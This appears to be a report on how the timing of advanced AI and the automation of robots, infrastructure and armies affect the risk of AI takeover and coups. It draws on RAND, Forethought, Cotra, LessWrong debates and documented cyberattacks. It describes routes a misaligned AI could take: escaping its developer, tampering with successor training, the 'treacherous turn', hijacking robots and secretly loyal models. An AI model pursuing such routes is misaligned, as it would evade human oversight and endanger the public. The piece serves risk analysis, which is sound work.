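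The last objection is that an AI might not care whether it dies. AI Impacts answers that the usual reason for expecting an AI to kill everyone is that it wants resources to pursue long-term goals, and an AI with long-term goals has a reason to survive. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. The group accepts that an AI might kill others and then itself, as people sometimes do.

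One reader wrote that an AI would obviously need a habitable world for more than zero days, and that the interesting question was how many. The reader thought AI Impacts had overstated the difficulties because it had not tried to solve them as an AI in that position would, and so had missed obvious ways to reduce them. This is a fair criticism. AI Impacts' argument gives an AI a strong reason to wait until it can look after itself, but no reason to give up the plan.

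The answer about detection also gets weaker in a more automated world. AI Impacts assumes that an AI practising chip manufacture would look suspicious. But if Cotra is right that companies will race to automate chip plants and data centres, people will pay for AI to learn these skills and will treat a fully automated chip plant as a commercial success. A misaligned system could then find out whether it could survive without people by doing its job. Neither Cotra nor AI Impacts connects this to when advanced AI arrives, but it follows from their claims that the answer would be weaker the more of the chain companies had automated by then.

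### Testing AI while it still needs people

The LessWrong contributor who thought people could safely test bodiless AIs slightly smarter than themselves gave as a second reason that those AIs would have no legal rights. The contributor named three ways this could go wrong and thought all of them unlikely. Slightly superhuman AI might manipulate people on a large scale, become vastly more capable within weeks or months, or quickly invent destructive nanotechnology.

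One of the critics who thought persuading people would be enough said AI could run companies the size of countries without any progress in robotics. The contributor agreed that AI would have very large effects but did not think they would be catastrophic.

Another critic described how a misaligned system could gain power without robots. It could copy itself out of the company that made it, earn money through crime or by undercutting other AI services, and perhaps ally with a hostile state. Or it could stay inside the company and tamper with the training of the next, more powerful model. These routes are a serious problem for the third premise, because an AI could take them without waiting for automation. But they are slower than using a robot army, and people might notice and stop the AI at any stage.

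Others in the same discussion doubted that a data centre needs many people. Solar panels keep working without attention, and one participant thought that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run unattended for weeks or months. AIs could also stockpile energy, shut down parts of the grid in an orderly way, or work from a data centre connected directly to its own power station. A single site might well run this way for the first months. After that, cooling systems and other equipment would need repairs, and the chips would last only a few years, so the AIs would have to build capable robots within that time.

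Someone also asked whether AI companies would use the opportunity, and said they would be surprised if a major company spent more than five person-years on such tests, or if the tests lowered a sensible outsider's estimate of the danger by more than a tenth. The contributor expected companies to do far more, because the economic stakes would be high and governments would be regulating AI by then.

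The tests might also mislead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and attacks once it is strong. An AI that needs people has a reason to behave well whatever its goals, so good behaviour during this period is weaker evidence than it looks. Matthew Barnett, a frequent writer on AI risk, is more optimistic. He argued in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in April 2024 that people should be able to tell whether a slightly superhuman AI is taking bad actions, because judging work is usually easier than producing it. Developers could correct the AI during training and then use it to help align its successors. In other comments, Barnett said that the language models of the time followed instructions and showed no sign of a long-term plan to seize power, and that even an AI capable of a violent takeover would probably do better by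 compromising. He accepted that evidence from those models might not apply to far more capable ones.

Even imperfect tests are worth having, and there could be less time for them if advanced AI arrives late. If capable robots came first, researchers would have to test a system that might already be able to replace the people who could switch it off.

The time lost to a late arrival depends on when machines could replace the last necessary people. The table shows the length of the testing period under three assumptions. The first uses Cotra's view that the AI industry would adopt new abilities within a couple of years, the second is only an illustration, and the third uses Lee's median date for self-sufficient AI.

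| When machines could replace the last necessary people | Advanced AI arrives at the end of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years of advanced AI | 2 years at most | 2 years at most | 2 years at most |
| End of 2045 | 18 years | 10 years | none |
| End of 2076 | 49 years | 41 years | 31 years |

Delay does the most harm in the middle case, where early arrival would give researchers 18 years and late arrival would give them none. If AI can automate everything within two years, even early arrival would give them little time. If Lee is right, they would have three decades even after arrival in 2045. The second and third rows assume that advanced AI would not speed up the building of robots. If it did, early arrival would give researchers less time than those rows show, so the table probably overstates the advantage of early arrival.

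Cotra comes close to making the point about arrival dates. She writes that if AI takes several more years to develop the abilities needed for self-sufficiency, earlier AI systems will already have automated much of the supply chain, and companies will be able to fit the newest systems into it quickly. She offers this as a reason to expect self-sufficient AI soon after those abilities exist, but doesn't conclude that an earlier arrival would be safer.

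### Extinction and takeover

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes a study at RAND, an American research organisation, of what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Vermeer's team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician examined whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. After looking at nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, they concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. Even detonating all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors.

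The team identified four things that an AI would need, and thought the attempt would fail if any one was missing:

1. The AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat, such as nuclear launch systems or chemical factories.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further action after society had begun to collapse.

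Vermeer does not discuss arrival dates, but a more automated world would make three of the four requirements on this list easier for an AI to meet. The second becomes easier because an AI can control a chemical plant run by software more easily than one with a human crew. The third becomes easier because an AI with more machines needs fewer helpers and has fewer people to deceive. The fourth is close to self-sufficiency, which automation also makes easier, though the AI would have to last only until it had finished.

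People who work on existential risk objected on LessWrong that RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everyone. When German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam in 1940, they killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else, including causing human extinction. The critics also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to RAND's three methods. They noted that the full study treats widespread, generally capable robots as a requirement for the pandemic scenario, but they thought an AI could hire or convince people instead.

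The critics are right that takeover is easier to achieve than extinction, and Cotra agrees. She thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She also thinks it could become self-sufficient later, partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needed. Human rulers have always depended on other people for food, fuel and repairs, and many dictators have stayed in power for decades. Dependence protects people only if enough of the necessary workers can jointly refuse to work.

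The bombing of Rotterdam worked because the German army was already in the Netherlands and could occupy the country afterwards. An AI that threatened a government into surrendering would also need a way to enforce its orders, either through police, soldiers and officials or, if they refused, through machines that could replace them.

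## Taking control of robots, vehicles and infrastructure

An AI with no robots of its own might use other people's. Hospitals, farms, warehouses and water companies own millions of software-controlled machines, and the later advanced AI arrives, the more of them there will be. Their owners bought them to move boxes or pump water, but anyone who got control of the software could use them for other things.

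### How someone else's machine becomes a lever

Suppose a town's water company has a pump that an engineer used to visit twice a day. The company fits a modem so that she can adjust the pump from her desk. Anyone else who can reach the modem and get the pump's controller to accept their commands can run the pump too. If one contractor fitted the same equipment for 200 other towns, someone who got into the first pump could probably get into the rest.

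The most basic protection is to keep machines off the internet. Power and water companies try to run their pumps and turbines on separate networks, but the separation is often less complete than they think. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in July 2026 that even utilities with good security should check for unrecorded modems installed by suppliers or contractors.

A machine that strangers can reach may reject their orders because it checks for a password or digital signature. Its maker has an easier way in, since many modern machines install whatever updates the maker sends. A government that could give the maker orders, or an AI that got control of the maker's update system, could send updates to every such machine the company had sold.

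A hijacked machine can still do only what its hardware allows. A hijacked pump can flood a street but can't drive a lorry. Some protections also work without software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the controller is doing. Some industrial controllers have a key switch that prevents remote changes to the program while the key is in the "run" position. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a notice from the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, advises water companies to leave the key there except during updates.

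Variety limits how far an attack spreads. If a city's lifts come from six manufacturers, a flaw in one company's software affects only some of them. Shared parts remove this protection, and buyers often can't see which parts are shared. Unitree, a Chinese company that makes humanoid and four-legged robots, builds several models on the same underlying software, so a single flaw affected all of them, according to *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database. Similarly, the FBI and EPA noticed that outside firms had set up several of the water companies' networks in much the same way, which could help an attacker repeat a success.

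Owners also notice when their equipment misbehaves. They can cut the power, disconnect the network, reload a clean copy of the program or run the equipment by hand. An attacker who wants to keep control for more than a few hours has to prevent all of that.

### RAND's threat analysis

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, RAND, September 2025) examines what could happen if someone combined AGI with large numbers of robots. It defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, which is close to what this report means by advanced AI. The paper counts driverless cars, drones, and household and business machines as robots. There are far more of these than there are civilian and military workers in the US federal government, so the officials responsible for protecting the public would be heavily outnumbered.

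They warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from acting for an adversary. They describe this as an insider threat, because the robots would already be in homes, offices and other places where people had let them in. Their table sets out what different attackers might do with them:

| Who directs the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
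|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalks or threatens leaders, officials and their families | Continuing campaign of violence | Insurgency | General warfare |
| Organised group | Stalks or threatens opposing groups | Series of assaults | Terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| One person | Stalks people and their families, extorts money | Isolated assaults | Mass-casualty event | None listed |

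The table covers people who use AGI, but Vermeer and his co-authors say that a misaligned AGI could also coordinate large-scale attacks. They present these as possibilities and don't estimate how likely they are. They think that robots will do more good than harm in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly.

Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, in which some hijacked machines set off explosions at fuel stores while others block the roads and railways. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. People would stop trusting robots until someone found the flaw that let the attackers in. If robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, there might also be too few trained people to rebuild.

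The point about repair workers matters most for comparing earlier and later arrival dates for advanced AI, though the paper doesn't make that comparison. A port that has 500 human electricians today might have 50 after twenty years of automation, and nobody would dare to switch back on the robots that had replaced the other 450.

RAND's researchers think general-purpose robots are riskier than specialised ones because a hijacker could use them for more things. Someone who took over a robot vacuum cleaner might spy on a family through its camera, while someone who took over a humanoid could use it to open doors and pick up tools. The researchers think the worst combination is a robot that moves around easily, handles objects skilfully and carries enough computing power to run AGI on board. Onboard computing matters because cutting the network connection would stop a remotely controlled robot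 but not one that carried its own AI. One design rule they suggest is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires.

This ranking is based on how many kinds of harm a robot can do, but a specialised machine can do more harm of one kind than a general-purpose robot. A forty-tonne driverless lorry can only drive, yet it could kill many more people in a crowd than a humanoid could. Vehicles and drones would cause much of the damage in the port example. For a takeover, though, general-purpose robots probably matter more, because lorries can't replace workers who refuse to cooperate.

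### Attacks on power, water and refrigeration

Past sabotage of this kind of equipment gives some evidence about how well its protections work. On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, hackers attacked more than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a manufacturing company, and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency team, found that the hackers' only aim was destruction. They damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms, and the grid operator lost remote control of the sites, but the farms kept generating electricity. At the heating plant, the hackers had spent a long time inside the network and gained powerful accounts, but security software blocked their destructive program when they tried to run it.

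In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed another attack from December 2025, on a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. This time the attackers shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's water. The operators reacted quickly, so the outage was short and nobody lost heating. The attackers got in partly because of a badly configured private mobile network. CERT Polska surveyed organisations that use such networks and found that the same configuration was common in Poland. It believes many organisations abroad use it too.

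American water companies faced a wider campaign in July 2026. CISA counted more than 100 systems that attackers had targeted that month, in at least 12 states, and said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). But the FBI and EPA received reports of flooding and of lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Some places told residents to boil their water, and some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period.

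The United States has about 151,000 water plants (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the campaign targeted fewer than one in a thousand. The harm to each utility depended partly on whether the hijacked device controlled equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could run the equipment by hand.

People can step in only if they know something is wrong. CISA warned on 22 July that Iranian hackers had altered controllers so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting the operators, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer. The head of intelligence at Dragos, an industrial security company, said the operators' screens look normal while this happens.

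Hackers whom the Telegraph described as backed by Iran got into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days. The Telegraph found no effect on the country's wider power supply, according to *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026). The public still doesn't know what type of plant it was or which devices the hackers reached.

The closest anyone has come to controlling many machines at once was an attack on French supermarkets. On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers changed the defrosting settings of refrigeration systems at about 700 shops. Large amounts of food spoiled and at least 15 fires broke out, according to ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). The shops belonged to several competing groups, including Carrefour, Leclerc and Intermarché, so separate ownership did not protect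 them. In November a second wave hit more than 100 sites across Europe, and French blood banks had to move some blood to other cold stores.

France blamed units of Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the attack and called it the first cyber campaign on French territory carried out purely for sabotage (Poireault, 2026, *France Blames Iran for Supermarket Fridge Hack*). Iran denied responsibility. One group gave orders to machines in 700 buildings on the same night, but it could only make them warm up. The same reach over machines that could walk or drive would be far more dangerous.

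CyberAv3ngers, a group that governments and security companies link to Iran, has since begun another campaign against water and energy companies in the United States and Britain. Geller (2026), in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities*, reported on 4 December that the group had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety processes. Such sabotage could weaken safety systems that rely on software, though it would not affect a spring-loaded valve.

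### Flaws in robots and cars

Most of the evidence about robots comes from security researchers, who take over machines they own and publish what they find. In 2025 two researchers found that Unitree had installed an apparent backdoor, a hidden way in, on its Go1 robot dog. It let outsiders spy on customers around the world, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025).

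In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw that gave attackers complete control of four newer Unitree models, two of them humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that an infected robot could infect others within wireless range without human help. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing one of the affected models at the time. The researchers had told Unitree about the flaw in May, but the company stopped replying in July. After they published it, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes.

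Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, took full control of Unitree's G1 humanoid in 2026. He too thought the attack could spread from robot to robot, but he had tested it only on two robots in one room. This time Unitree responded quickly, and Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that an update on 1 September apparently blocks the attack.

The same article describes the first findings from an open database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Attackers could exploit about 79% of 1,134 flaws over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the machine. The compilers judged that 81 of the 255 flaws specific to robots could seriously affect physical safety. They could confirm a fix for only half of the 255, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. Many robots stay in use for years, so a world that had been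 buying them for longer could have accumulated more old flaws.

Cars have had similar problems. In 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a moving Jeep over the internet. Many other vehicles had the same weakness, and the Jeep's maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million.

### One supplier, many machines

A supplier can reach far more machines at once than any of these researchers did. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks had to stop some services. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, but technicians still had to repair many of the crashed computers one at a time.

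The outage was accidental, and nobody could use the computers while they were down. Still, it shows how quickly one company's update can affect organisations that have nothing else in common. An attacker who wanted to use the machines instead of crashing them would need an update that worked properly and went unnoticed, which is harder.

Home robots can share a supplier in the same way. In 2026 a researcher found that software credentials taken from one Shark robot vacuum could be used to command other Shark vacuums. He tested this only on two he had bought, and gained remote control of the second one. He then monitored one region of the vacuums' cloud service for 24 hours. About 674,000 vacuums gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature, though he didn't try to control them.

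SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the problem on its own servers that July, and owners did not have to install anything. A shared system that lets an attacker reach every machine at once also lets the maker repair them all at once, as long as the maker still controls the system.

### From a night's damage to lasting control

All these cases fall well short of what an AI would have to do to take over, which is to direct many different machines towards a common purpose for long enough that people could not undo the result. The attackers disrupted individual plants for hours or days, or did one simple thing to many machines overnight, and the researchers controlled one or two robots.

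The time limit may be harder to overcome than the number of machines. In an invented example, if an AI hijacked a million robots and people recovered or disabled half of the remaining ones each day, it would have fewer than a thousand after ten days. The robots also need electricity. A humanoid like the prototype Lee described, which runs for an hour or two on a battery, would have to recharge at least twelve times a day to keep working, so cutting the power to its building would soon stop it.

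Even a day of control might be enough if an AI needed only to stop the army and police from responding while it seized something it could hold for longer. If the hijacked robots could also take over power stations and repair shops on the first day, people might not be able to regain control of the other systems. This is much more plausible in a world where general-purpose robots already do most of the work in those places.

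AI would help attackers most by reducing the skill and time they need. Hackers used to need a copy of an industrial device, or long study of its manuals, before they could attack it. Experts told Sabin that AI makes this preparation faster and less dependent on expertise, without fundamentally changing how hackers break in. The US National Security Agency and other agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were already using AI-generated tools against industrial controllers in the United States, in sectors including manufacturing, energy, water and chemicals (NSA, 2026). *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026) argues that generative AI has also made it easier to attack consumer robots such as lawnmowers and window cleaners, which used to be safer because few people knew how to attack them.

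Using different makes of machine would give less protection against an AI that could learn new systems quickly. Six makes of lift are safer than one mainly because an attacker has to study six systems, and an AI that could study each in an afternoon would lose little time. It could also direct thousands of different machines at once, while a human group would need a large staff to do that.

Better AI might also weaken the encryption that machines often use to tell genuine updates from forged ones. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the NSA said in December 2026 that AI companies had told it about discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to encryption systems. If an AI could forge the signatures on updates, it could send its own updates to machines from many makers without first breaking into each company.

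Intelligence helps an AI less against physical limits. However clever it is, it can't turn a key switch from a distance or make a fridge move around. It might persuade someone to turn the key, but then it would depend on a person again. Coefficient Giving says that most ways of causing physical harm now depend on people, and that the most dangerous need several people to agree. Its questions for researchers include how bad attacks on widely deployed robots could get and how preventable they are.

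If advanced AI arrived later, some of the physical limits would be weaker even if the AI were no more capable. More machines would be able to move around and handle objects, so fewer would be limited to one narrow task. Fewer people might also know how to run equipment by hand. The FBI and EPA tell water companies to keep practising manual operation, and some companies had to rely on it in July 2026. A company whose pumps had run automatically for twenty years would find it harder to justify paying staff to practise, and they might not know how to run the pumps by hand during an attack.

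## Armed forces that need fewer soldiers

Armies and police forces own the machines that would be most useful in a takeover, and until recently nearly all of those machines needed a person to operate them. Someone who wanted to seize a country had to find soldiers willing to drive the tanks and arrest the ministers, and any of them could refuse or warn the other side. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. If machines replace soldiers, this check weakens, both on a president or general who wants to stay in power illegally and on a misaligned AI system that gets control of the machines.

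### When soldiers refuse

Soldiers' refusal to attack helped defeat the Soviet coup of August 1991. A group that included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, held out in the Russian parliament building, and thousands of civilians gathered around it. The commander of one group of tanks moved them to Yeltsin's side. The plotters planned to storm the building on the night of 20 August, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused, and senior army commanders also held back. Participants later disagreed about who had refused what, but nobody attacked, and the coup collapsed the next day. The plotters had formally commanded one of the largest armies in the world. If a few hundred armed robots had answered directly to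 the defence minister, the Alpha officers' refusal might not have prevented an attack.

Soldiers often fail to stop coups. According to Forethought, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and about as many failed. Soldiers consider which side is likely to win as well as whether an order is legal, so plotters try to look as if they have already won.

A plot is also harder to keep secret when it needs many people. Suppose, for illustration, that each person in a plot has a 1% chance of giving it away. A plot that needs 1,000 people will almost certainly leak. If machines replace half of them, the chance of keeping the secret is still below 1%. If machines replace 90%, it rises to 37%, and if only 20 people are left, it is 82%. An army could therefore automate a great deal before the risk of a leak fell much, but most of that risk would disappear as the last few hundred people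 were replaced. Real plotters would do better than these figures because they can choose the people they trust most, and finding 20 reliable people is much easier than finding 1,000.

A misaligned AI faces the same obstacle. If it forged a general's order to surround the country's parliament, it would have to fool the officers who received the order, and some of them would call to check. A robot unit that checked only the order's digital signature would carry it out if the signature was valid.

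### How AI could help a few people seize power

Forethought's researchers describe AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. This is a higher standard than advanced AI, which need not be able to do any physical work. They argue that AI meeting the higher standard would increase the risk of a coup in three ways, even in stable democracies.

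Leaders could have AI systems that are loyal to them personally. In an example from Forethought's report, an army buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers while tension with a rival country is rising. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody says which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, because military systems would get a lot of scrutiny. But even a leader who isn't planning a coup has reasons to want obedient robots. It is also hard to specify what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what is legal, and in wartime an army might deploy the robots before anyone has worked this out.

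Military robots could also have secret loyalties. If AI systems had replaced most of an AI company's researchers, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation could do the same to its successors, and the army might eventually buy the company's robots, which could pass every test and then join a coup. In 2025 Forethought's researchers thought this would be very difficult to do unnoticed, because the available methods produced only crude deception and took a lot of technical work. They expected it to become much easier once AI did the research, and they worried that outside auditors would have weaker AI than the company they were checking.

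Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. They could use it to hack the army's robots, disable some and send the rest into the streets. Forethought thinks one hack could work on many systems at once, because a single AI project might design most of an army's automated weapons in a hurry and reuse the same software. The group could also have its AI design and manufacture a new force in secret, or stage a more conventional coup with AI planning the strategy and writing the propaganda.

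Only some of these routes need automated forces to be in service already.

| Route | Does it need automated forces already in service? |
|---|---|
| A leader orders AI-run forces to break the law | Yes |
| A company's chief executive uses military AI that is secretly loyal to him | Yes |
| A small group hacks AI-run forces | Yes |
| A small group secretly builds its own automated weapons | No |
| Officers hack the army's AI adviser, which tells everyone the coup has already succeeded | No, but the army must rely on AI for advice |
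| A leader uses AI to win elections, divide opponents and find legal loopholes | No |

The first three routes would be unavailable, or much harder to use, if advanced AI arrived while people still did most of the fighting. But they could become available before an army was fully automated. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. A country with 500,000 soldiers and 3,000 armed robots might be at more risk than one would expect from the ratio if a single person controlled all the robots.

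Once in power, the group would not need to keep many supporters happy. Dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, but Forethought expects AI could replace all of them, including the people who had helped with the coup. A strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs.

The AI might also turn on the person using it. Forethought's researchers say that someone might stage a successful coup with a secretly misaligned AI, which might then take power for itself. A LessWrong commenter thought that such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, because the person staging it has to trust the AI with the job and can't easily have people supervise it. The distinction between misuse and misalignment would then matter less than usual.

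The main objection is that machines could be better than soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. Soldiers went along with more than 200 successful coups. If developers trained every military robot to reject such orders, and tested the training thoroughly, a plotter could not win the robots over with money or threats. Forethought recommends this training, but also notes that AI systems tend to know less than people about what is going on around them, so a plotter could feed them false news or retrain them on it. Copies of one system would also tend to make the same mistake. In 1991 some Soviet officers were willing to use force and others weren't, and the plotters could not tell in advance who would be. But a plotter who could test one copy of a robot's software in private would know how all the copies would respond.

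### How far armies have automated

The war in Ukraine has the most automated front line so far. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones carry out about 95% of battlefield strikes and called for an "Army of Robots" (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day, and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026). By October the defence ministry's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many (Powers, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026).

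Most of Ukraine's attack drones still have a pilot who watches through the camera and can decide not to attack, as well as people who arm, launch and repair them, so these figures don't mean that machines have replaced 95% of its soldiers. A typical attack drone is also destroyed when it hits something, so the army doesn't accumulate anything like 10 million a year. Drones can't do much of what a coup needs soldiers for. They can kill someone at a checkpoint, for example, but can't search cars there.

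How many people a strike needs depends on how much of it the drone does alone. A person or the drone's software has to fly it to the area, spot a target, decide to attack, and steer it through the final approach. Jamming often cuts the radio link near the target, so armies have a strong reason to automate at least the steering. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that Russia and Ukraine have both used drones with AI that recognises targets, navigates and guides the drone to them. In Kuzakov and Martyshchenko's report for Radio Svoboda, *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), one person describes the AI spotting, from a kilometre away, a target that a human pilot might not see.

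A person still usually decides whether to attack. Activists at the UN talks in Geneva said armed drones that can strike on their own had appeared in a few cases, but no army had deployed them widely (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). This may soon change. McAuliffe, an expert on weapons technology, thinks it plausible that hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on a battlefield within a few years. Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026).

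The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Each combatant command directs forces from several services for a region or a type of mission. An internal memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the new command's start date, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo also schedules talks with Congress by the end of December and the choice of a commander by 7 January.

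The command's approved mission is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons, and nothing in it requires the weapons to choose their own targets. But the command would put drone programmes that are now scattered across the military under one four-star officer. That could make the programmes more efficient, but it conflicts with Forethought's advice that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The president already commands the whole military, so the new command would affect who gives orders less than it would affect how many of those orders go to machines. Creating the command requires legislation, which gives Congress some say, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has.

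Police forces have automated much less. In 2016 police in Dallas killed a gunman with a bomb delivered by a robot, but officers controlled the robot remotely throughout. San Francisco's supervisors voted in 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases and reversed the decision a week later after protests. Police forces are now trying out robot dogs and humanoids, such as the Unitree model in Nottinghamshire, but these are far from able to control a crowd. However, a leader whose army was largely automated might not need to automate the police too.

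### War, rivalry and the arrival date

Ukraine's record suggests that war does much more than the passing of time to automate armies. In late 2023, Zelensky's pledge to make one million drones a year met scepticism, but less than three years later he put output at ten million a year. The stock of factory robots grew 9% in 2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase would take 27 years. Ukraine expanded its drone output so quickly because it was short of soldiers and facing a much larger enemy. Machines increasingly hold its front line for the same reason, as Livingstone reported in *'We don't have infantry'* (2026).

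An army that stayed at peace until 2045 might therefore be less automated than Ukraine's was in 2026. Armies also sometimes give up weapons. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has a little over 12,000 now. If the war in Ukraine ended, relations between the great powers improved, and advanced AI arrived in 2035, there could be fewer armed drones then than there are today.

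Time still matters indirectly, because more years mean more chances for a war to start. As an illustration, if the chance of a major war that pushed the great powers to automate were 2% a year, it would be about 15% over the eight years from the end of 2027 to the end of 2035, and about 30% over the 18 years to the end of 2045. Rivalry can also push them to automate without any fighting, since each side has to keep upgrading or risk falling behind. Forethought expects this pressure to drive military automation and thinks AI will increase the pressure by speeding up the development of new weapons.

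That last point makes the argument from arrival dates harder to apply to armies than to homes or factories. Suppose advanced AI arrives in 2027, when people still do most of the fighting. Generals in several countries would then want it in their weapons as soon as possible, and they might automate more in three years than they otherwise would in fifteen. Armies would still become automated, but they would do so after the AI arrived, under more pressure and with less experience.

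Whether that order is safer depends on who is trying to take power. A misaligned system that appeared in 2027 would have few armed machines to seize, which would give researchers some of the time for testing that they could lose if AI arrived later. A president planning a coup can wait until the robots are in service, so the date AI arrives matters less in his case than whether anyone has limited his control over the robots by then. Forethought later compared arrival dates and expected a long delay to reduce the risk of AI takeover but not the risk of extreme concentration of power, which gives some support to this distinction.

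### Whether rules would come in time

If advanced AI arrives later, governments will have more time to decide who may command automated forces and when a person has to approve an attack. On 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to work out the elements of a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028. An arrival in December 2027 would come two months after the American command is due to start work and before the Geneva talks are due to finish. An arrival in 2035 would give governments about seven years after the talks' deadline to agree on rules and put them into practice.

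Some evidence suggests that they could use the time well. In 1995 the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them on a large scale. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required its autonomous weapons to leave commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Most of the countries in Geneva favoured a binding agreement, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

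The evidence is stronger that rules, at least international ones, will lag behind the weapons. Diplomats have been discussing these weapons for more than a decade, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin by 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations, but they failed. Decisions need consensus, so any one country can block them, and the states that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. McAuliffe sees the same pattern in Russia and Ukraine, where she fears that the advantages of autonomous drones will lead both sides to stop having humans decide on targets at all.

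Blinding lasers were also much easier to give up than drones would be, because no army depended on them. War can undo rules as well as delay them. In 2025, five European countries that border Russia gave notice that they were leaving the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. If rules on autonomous weapons last only while countries feel safe, rules agreed during extra years of peace would fail just when armies are automating fastest.

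The Geneva rules would also do little to prevent coups, even if every country signed them. They concern how armies fight wars, especially how to keep people in control of decisions to kill. A rule that a person must approve each attack stops an AI from acting alone, but a plotter can satisfy it with one loyal officer, and someone willing to overthrow a government is unlikely to be deterred by a treaty.

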